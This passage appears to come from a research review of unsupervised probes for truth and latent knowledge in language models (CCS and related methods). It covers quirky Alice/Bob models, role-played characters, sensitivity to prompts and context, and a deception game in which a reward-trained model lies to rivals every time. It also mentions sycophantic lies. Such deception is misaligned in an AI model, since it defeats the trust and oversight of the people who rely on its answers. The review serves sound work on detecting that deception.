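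Farquhar and colleagues add that the simulated speakers need not be human or ignorant. A capable system may think through a claim by considering what would follow if its own view were wrong. It might then represent the beliefs of a near-copy of itself that differs only on that claim. Those beliefs would pass the same consistency tests, and the copy would know as much as the system about every other subject. Burns's idea of finding the human view by its uncertainty on very hard questions would therefore not exclude the copy.

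They also consider it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others, which would give researchers something besides consistency to search for. They tried to find a way to use this difference but failed.

Burns imagined a model that treats a text as coming from a mixture of possible speakers and simulates each one that is likely enough. He expected few speakers to matter for any one text. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a careful expert wrote a prompt, a 30% chance that a confused beginner did, and a 0.1% chance for each of a hundred other kinds of writer. Representing the expert's and the beginner's answers would improve the model's predictions considerably, but representing any one other writer's answer would barely help.

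Huben and Burns may both be right, because a model *can* represent more speakers than it does on a typical question. CCS trains on many questions at once, so it favors features that are active on most of them. Even if a model can represent many speakers, there could therefore be few candidate features for any one set of prompts. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if some features appear only with particular prompts, the model's own knowledge may be one of them, and so could be missing from the candidates.

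### Models that err for one character

Researchers can study how a model stores different speakers' answers by training it on characters whose errors they know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks. The resulting 96 models are truthful when the prompt mentions Alice and systematically wrong when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 78 for 23 + 45. The EleutherAI team later tested VINC-S on models of this kind.

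Mallen and Belrose considered three ways in which a model might store the characters' answers:

- It represents a character's answers only when the prompt mentions that character.
- It represents every character's answers all the time.
- It always represents the truth, or the view of some typical character, and adjusts its output to suit whoever is speaking.

With many characters, these three cases would give very different counts. In the first, each prompt would add only the answers of the character it names, and truth might be missing. In the second, the number of candidates would grow with the number of characters, even on prompts that name none of them. In the third, there would be one central candidate plus whatever the model is about to output.

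Probes trained on Alice's answers kept giving correct answers when the prompt named Bob, and probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to the model's output when the prompt named Alice. Both sets of answers therefore seem to remain readable whichever name appears, which counts against the first possibility, at least for two characters. The effect was clearest in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output. This fits an idea Varma mentioned to Filan, that a model may work out what is true before it works out what a character would say.

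These probes used labels. CCS and CRC-TPC did less well, as their average AUROC on Bob's hard questions shows:

| Training questions | CCS | CRC-TPC |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's easy questions | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.61 | 0.63 |

A mean-difference probe, trained with labels on Alice's easy questions, reached 0.72. The models themselves scored 0.80 on Alice's hard questions.

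Adding Bob's questions to the training set made both unsupervised methods worse. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, CCS fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The methods may have found Bob's answers instead of truth, but the larger training set also contained harder questions, which could also explain the drop. The averages don't show which explanation is right, because a score near 0.5 could mean that every probe was close to chance, or that some tracked truth and others tracked Bob's answers. Mallen and Belrose kept only the lowest-loss run of ten for CCS, so their results don't show how many different truth-like features the ten runs found.

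They also scored ten million random probes and concluded that a few bits are enough to specify a direction that separates true from false in Bob's prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Three bits, for instance, would mean that about one random direction in eight reaches that score. But many of these directions may classify the prompts in nearly the same way.

### Fifteen characters in a newer model

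More recent work has used many more characters, though with labeled probes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. For each one, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as a claim about the ether that supposedly carried light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

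The probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the scores of false statements the character believed by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest rise, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. That rise was measured on false statements about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them.

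Prompting a model to play a character therefore seems to leave the truth direction largely intact. However, for all 15 characters, both prompting and fine-tuning favored the falsehoods the character believed over those it would have rejected.

The model must also represent the character's answers in some form, because it produces them. An unsupervised probe might find this second feature, which a labeled probe is not trained to find. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far their characters moved the truth direction, but did not search for directions that represent the characters' beliefs.

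### Counting candidates as the number of characters grows

None of these experiments varies the number of characters and counts the candidates. Farquhar and colleagues used one character, Mallen and Belrose used two, and Sturgeon and colleagues used fifteen, one at a time. An experiment that did both could work like this:

1. Divide a large set of yes/no questions into 100 topics. Create $k$ characters, each of whom is wrong about a random half of the topics. Any two characters then agree on about half of the questions, and each agrees with the truth on half.
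2. Fine-tune copies of a current model on texts by these characters, with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Vary the wording so that a probe cannot succeed by matching words.
3. Train CCS from many seeds on prompts that name one character, and separately on prompts that name none. Keep the probes with low loss on held-out pairs.
4. Compare each probe's answers with the truth, with each character's answers, with combinations of these, and with the word the model is about to predict.
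5. Count the distinct labelings found for each $k$.

The prompts that name nobody would test Burns's hypothesis most directly. As $k$ grows, the count on these prompts should level off at a small number if he is right and keep rising if Huben is. If some features need a particular prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, these prompts would give few candidates, but each name added to a prompt would bring up a new one, and the total over all prompts would rise with $k$.

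The number of seeds limits what the experiment can find. If all $k$ characters are equally likely to attract a probe, $n$ seeds will find on average

$$k\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n\right]$$

of them. For 50 seeds, as in the 2023 experiments, this gives:

| Characters | Average number found |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 25.5 |
| 64 | 34.9 |

So the count would start to level off even if the model represented every character equally well, and sooner if some characters were more prominent. As $k$ grows, researchers would have to add seeds until the count stops changing. The contrastive eigenproblem needs no seeds, but its eigenvectors can mix the answers of several characters when several features are equally strong.

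Characters added by fine-tuning may also differ from those a model learns from ordinary text. The historical figures would provide a check, since models learn about Darwin during their original training and researchers can find out what he believed.

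## Whether the candidates change with prompt wording, task and model

Researchers could run CCS on questions with known answers, list the candidates and pick out the one for truth. They would then want to use that candidate on questions that people cannot answer, which will probably be harder and worded differently. This works only if the new prompts produce the same candidates. The experiments with planted words and opinions showed that a deliberate distraction can change what a probe finds, but any practical use also involves changes in wording, task and model.

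### Evidence on both sides in 2023

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the pooled CCS probe nearly matched separate probes for each dataset, which suggests that a candidate can carry over between tasks. Results were more mixed in Roger's suffix test, which added text after the answer and read the activations at the end of that text instead of at the answer word. On UnifiedQA, this did not affect accuracy. On GPT-J's last layer, a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. Probes trained with labels stayed accurate with the same endings, so truth was still linearly readable even though CCS no longer found it.

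CCS performed better with the suffixes eight layers before GPT-J's last layer. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer keeps mainly the information that helps predict the next word, and that a suffix changes which information does. Burns replied that his team had seen something similar with a misleading prompt, where intermediate layers did better than later ones.

The researchers who added "Banana" and "Shed" to prompts also compared three ordinary prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question with an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "professor" prompt first introduced a Professor Smith, who had been told to take each question literally and not to fall for myths. The third prompt gave the same instructions without mentioning a professor.

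On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave better accuracy than the default, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. True and false answers also formed somewhat clearer groups in plots of the activations. These improvements therefore did not require the professor. On T5-11B, most results were near chance with any prompt, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no clear pattern.

The researchers argued that a truth-detecting method should not depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. But such an instruction may lead the model to evaluate the answers more carefully, which would make truth more prominent in its activations. The comparison shows that wording affects the leading candidate, but it doesn't show what the probes found instead of truth under the default prompt.

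### Three reasons for a changed direction

If a probe trained under one prompt points in a different direction from a probe trained under another, there are three main explanations:

- **A new feature.** The second prompt makes the model represent another property, and the second probe reads it.
- **A moved feature.** The model represents the same property along a different direction.
- **A correlate.** One of the probes reads something that merely matched truth on its training prompts.

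The angle between the probes cannot distinguish these cases, and sometimes there is nothing to explain, since nearly orthogonal probes can give the same answers. The following tests are more informative:

| Test | New feature | Moved feature | Correlate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the old probe, unchanged, on the new prompt | works if the old feature is still there | fails | fails where the correlate and truth differ |
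| Train a new probe and compare its answers to the same questions | answers differ | same answers, including the mistakes | answers differ where the correlate and truth differ |
| Retrain the old probe with examples that separate truth from the correlate | little change | little change | the probe changes and works more widely |

Only a new feature adds a candidate. A moved feature doesn't change the number of distinct sets of answers, but researchers have to find it again under each prompt. A correlate was already a candidate, but researchers could not detect it from the training prompts.

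A probe trained on both prompts can classify statements correctly under each even if the prompts share no truth feature. Suppose that truth moves the activations by +1 or −1 along the first axis under prompt A and along the second axis under prompt B, and that nothing else varies. A probe trained on one prompt then fails on the other. But the direction $(1, 1)$ gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1 under both prompts. A labeled probe trained on both would find this direction and seem to have found one shared feature. Testing it on a third prompt, left out of training, would show whether the feature is really shared.

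Success on pooled data is stronger evidence when the probe is unsupervised. In the same example, CCS is equally likely to find $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, the second of which reverses all the answers under prompt B. If five datasets each had a separate feature, the signs would match across all five only one time in 16. Roger's pooled probe is therefore good evidence of a shared feature if he chose one sign for all the datasets, but he does not say in his post whether he did.

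### Asking whether a statement is correct

The most detailed study of wording, from April 2026, used probes trained on labeled data, so it gives only indirect evidence about how many candidates unsupervised probes find. Poulis and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with two to nine billion parameters. They gave the models either a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", or the same statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained a probe at every layer for each version of the prompt.

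In early and middle layers, the two probes had low cosine similarity on every task and were almost orthogonal on simple facts. But probes from different instructions were closely aligned with each other, even though one prompt asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and another asked whether the model could evaluate the statement.

Further controls on the 8-billion-parameter Llama show which part of the prompt matters:

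| Added before the statement | Added after it | Similarity to the bare-statement probe |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | low |
| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | high |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | low in most layers, but higher than with the question |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | low in most layers, but higher than with the question |

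The question alone hardly changes the direction, but "Answer:" after a meaningless sentence changes it considerably. The probes read the last token, where the model has just finished reading a bare statement but is about to reply if the prompt ends in "Answer:". A probe on prompts ending in "Answer:" may therefore read the model's upcoming reply, which matches the truth whenever the model is right. Poulis and colleagues did not study the models' replies, so this explanation is untested. If it is correct, the feature must be more general than a particular next word, because prompts that call for different words give similar directions.

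They also applied the bare-statement probes, unchanged, to the prompts with the question and "Answer:". Performance dropped sharply at some layers but not others on single facts and their negations, and substantially at every layer on statements that require counting. On arithmetic, the largest drop was at layer 12, where the probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65 even on its own prompts. So low similarity between the old and new probes did not always mean that the old one failed. Where it did fail, a new probe could usually still distinguish true statements from false ones. This could be because the truth feature moved or because a probe had found something that only correlates with truth. Comparing how the two probes classify the same statements would help to decide between these explanations, but the study reports only AUROCs and angles.

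### From simple facts to counting and arithmetic

Changing the task had a larger effect than changing the wording. Poulis and colleagues used nine tasks about city locations and arithmetic, with an increasing number of steps. At layer 25 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" classified simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96, which rose to 1.0 when the prompt included instructions. A probe trained on two-step sums classified the facts poorly when the prompt had no instructions but reached 0.96 when it did. Instructions therefore bring some of the truth directions for different tasks closer together in this model. In the Gemma models, instructions mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

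Counting is harder. One task is to count the cities on a list that are in a given country. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, whereas one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A probe can therefore still partly read truth from the longer lists, but not along the direction learned from the short ones. Almost all of the drop came between two cities and three. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country, so the first probe may have learned the result of that check rather than of counting.

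Unsupervised probes face a further difficulty, because they favor directions of high variance. Poulis and colleagues report how much of the activations' variance lies along each labeled truth direction at layer 25:

| Task | Along the truth direction | Along the largest direction orthogonal to it |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
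| Counting over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic, one step | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, three steps | 0.5% | 28.2% |

The table's figures are for single statements. Contrast pairs would remove much of the competing variation, since both halves of a pair contain the same cities or numbers. Even so, the table suggests that truth is one of the most prominent features on simple facts but a minor one on problems with several steps. The questions for which people most want such probes will mostly involve several steps, and a search on those questions could return a different list of candidates even if the model represented the same features.

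The candidates also depend on the layer. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe trained on affirmative facts in layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. Poulis and colleagues traced this to the general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ from *Truth is Universal*. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, so someone counting there would find two truth-related directions of roughly equal strength. By layer 16, $t_G$ had overtaken $t_P$, which then faded.

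### Text that comes before the question

Real questions usually come with other text, such as a document or an earlier claim. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how such text affects probes trained with labels and unsupervised probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models. The prompts stated a premise, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then a conclusion, such as that its shortest days are in December.

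On science questions with Llama-2-7b, a probe trained on labeled prompts without premises gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 when no premise preceded them. Supporting premises raised the average to 0.78, and contradicting premises lowered it to 0.24. A probe for truth given the context should respond this way, but premises that were unrelated or made of random characters typically changed the probabilities about as much as relevant ones did. Training on prompts with premises roughly halved this unwanted effect.

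The unsupervised probes depended more on the training prompts. Schouten and colleagues used a variant of CCS that makes the two halves of each pair mirror images of each other, and that converges more reliably. These are its best accuracies over all layers, next to those of a labeled probe:

| Dataset | Probe | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | unsupervised | 63% | 87% |
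| Science questions | labeled | 93% | 96% |
| Descriptions of pictures | unsupervised | 63% | 88% |
| Descriptions of pictures | labeled | 84% | 94% |

On the descriptions of pictures, the unsupervised probe clearly found a correlate of truth. The model never sees the pictures, so without the premise it can't know whether a description is true. The probe still scored 63% while hardly responding to premises. Schouten and colleagues attribute this to a known flaw in the dataset: the wording of a description often predicts its label. The science questions are more worrying because the labeled probe could detect truth there without premises, and the unsupervised probe mostly missed it.

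Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activations before a false completion from those before a true one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. The two difference vectors were nearly orthogonal in early layers, and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle stayed level or grew again, depending on the dataset. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vectors further than passages that agreed with it.

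The angle never reached zero, and Adarsh and colleagues conclude that the models keep distinct representations with and without context. A single truth feature could also produce this result, because each vector comes from one statement and so contains everything else that differs between the prompt supporting that statement and the prompt refuting it. If the shared truth component made up half of the squared length of both vectors and the other parts were unrelated, the angle would be 60 degrees even though the truth direction was the same in both. Averaging the vectors over many statements before computing the angle would remove most of this effect.

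### When truth and another feature coincide in training

A probe can change direction between prompts even when the feature it should read stays in place. Jayabahu demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026), using labeled probes and a simple game. The prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so training a probe to find one is the same calculation as training it to find the other. The ally prompts therefore don't determine which of the two the probe will follow. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the truth has an AUROC of exactly $1 - a$ for the required answer.

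One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. At its last layer, probes trained only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while probes trained on both ally and rival prompts reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the difference but not a nearly perfect reversal. The first set had learned a correlate of truth, which became clear only when prompts on which the two differ were added.

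Jayabahu also tested whether changes came from the probe or the model, and found that most of the apparent change came from retraining the probe. He gave 14 instructions about deceiving rivals to Llama-3.1-8B and trained a new probe on the ally prompts for each. The probes' AUROCs with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, trained under a fifteenth instruction and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For the instruction with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on ally prompts, but the new one scored 0.080 with rivals and the unchanged one 0.986.

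Reusing a probe without retraining it can also give misleading results. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In the reward-trained Gemma model, probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while new probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The original game states the bit in the prompt, so the first probes may have detected a stored copy of it rather than a judgment about what is true. Within the inference game, a probe trained on two of four prompt wordings in an instructed Gemma model scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward.

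Ying and colleagues created a similar conflict by asking Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be dishonest. Because the user expected false statements, the researchers labeled true ones as lies. A supervised probe trained on these examples had a below-chance AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which suggests that it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed. In ordinary prompts, true statements are usually also what the user expects, so adding more of these prompts would not separate the two.

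CCS, which trains without labels, has the same problem. If truth and another feature give the same answers on every training question, they count as one candidate on those questions. New prompts can split that candidate into two, as the questions about companies did with truth and Alice's opinion.

### More capable and instruction-tuned models

A better model might have a more stable truth feature. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, from June 2025, reports a test of this with labeled probes on Llama models. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

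| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently and that the models, not the probes, caused the earlier failures. The trend is clear, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. Although Llama-2-7B scored 0 of 6, Schouten and Bloem found a shared truth direction in that model at layer 16, using a dataset that contained both kinds of statement. The probes in the June 2025 test read layer 12 or 13 of the smaller Llama models, and in Llama-3.1-8B that is about where Poulis and colleagues found truth and polarity equally strong. More capable models may therefore have the same two directions but separate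 them earlier or make the general one stronger. Either change would make a search more likely to find truth, but the number of features would stay the same.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* extends the comparison to CCS itself, on 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. The study used pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups, so it tests a moral distinction and not factual truth. Its contradiction index measures whether a probe accepts or rejects both statements in a pair. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ those for the harmful one, the index is

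$$CI = p^+ \bar p^+ + p^- \bar p^-$$

Instruction-tuned models had lower values, higher accuracy and less variation across layers than base models. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the scores far more than rephrasing the statements did, so the probes responded to the negation.

However, the index is a weak measure of consistency. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has an index of $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$, although it distinguishes nothing. In the larger models, layers with at least 75% accuracy had a median index of 0.41, which is worse than that probe's. The study also averages ten CCS runs for each layer, so the results don't show whether the runs found one feature or several. The study therefore supports the claim that instruction tuning makes CCS steadier, but doesn't establish that tuning leaves fewer candidates.

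The training that turns a base model into a chat model can also separate truth-like features. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, again using labeled probes. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar change. Chat models therefore look more divided on sycophancy, while more capable models look more unified on negation, so a single trend toward fewer truth-like features cannot explain both results.

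### Whether the set grows, shrinks or shifts

The number of candidates under one prompt can stay the same while the total over all prompts rises. Suppose 20 wordings each bring up three candidates. The total is three if the candidates are the same every time and 60 if they are always new. Choosing among them takes 1.6 bits in the first case and 5.9 in the second, so even the worse case would not require many trusted labels.

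None of these studies counts either number. Their best-supported finding is that changing the prompt can change which feature a probe finds. Suffixes, premises and literal-minded instructions all changed the accuracy of unsupervised probes. In the suffix test and the science questions, probes trained with labels could still detect truth. A change in the prominence of existing features is enough to explain such cases.

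Some evidence suggests that the number of truth-like features grows as more subjects are included. Ying and colleagues erased everything that linear probes could use to detect one type of truth, such as logical truth, and then trained new probes on the other types. These probes remained perfect in their own domains but transferred to only some of the others. The researchers estimate that the largest part of the structure is shared by three to six domains, with smaller parts shared by all domains or unique to one. This suggests several overlapping features, but the evidence comes from labeled data, and an unsupervised search might find only the strongest.

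The total number of candidates may level off quickly if only the wording changes, since the differently worded instructions that Poulis and colleagues tried gave closely aligned directions. A direct test would put the same thousand questions into 20 wordings and group the probes from all of them by their answers, as in the counting procedure for a single set of prompts. A feature whose direction moved with the wording would still give the same answers, so it would count once. A new feature would add a new set of answers, and a correlate of the wording would give different answers when the wording changed.

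Trusted labels would also carry over between prompt wordings, because a label depends on the question, not the prompt. Labels for simple facts would carry over less easily to problems with many steps, where a feature that matches truth on simple facts may no longer do so.
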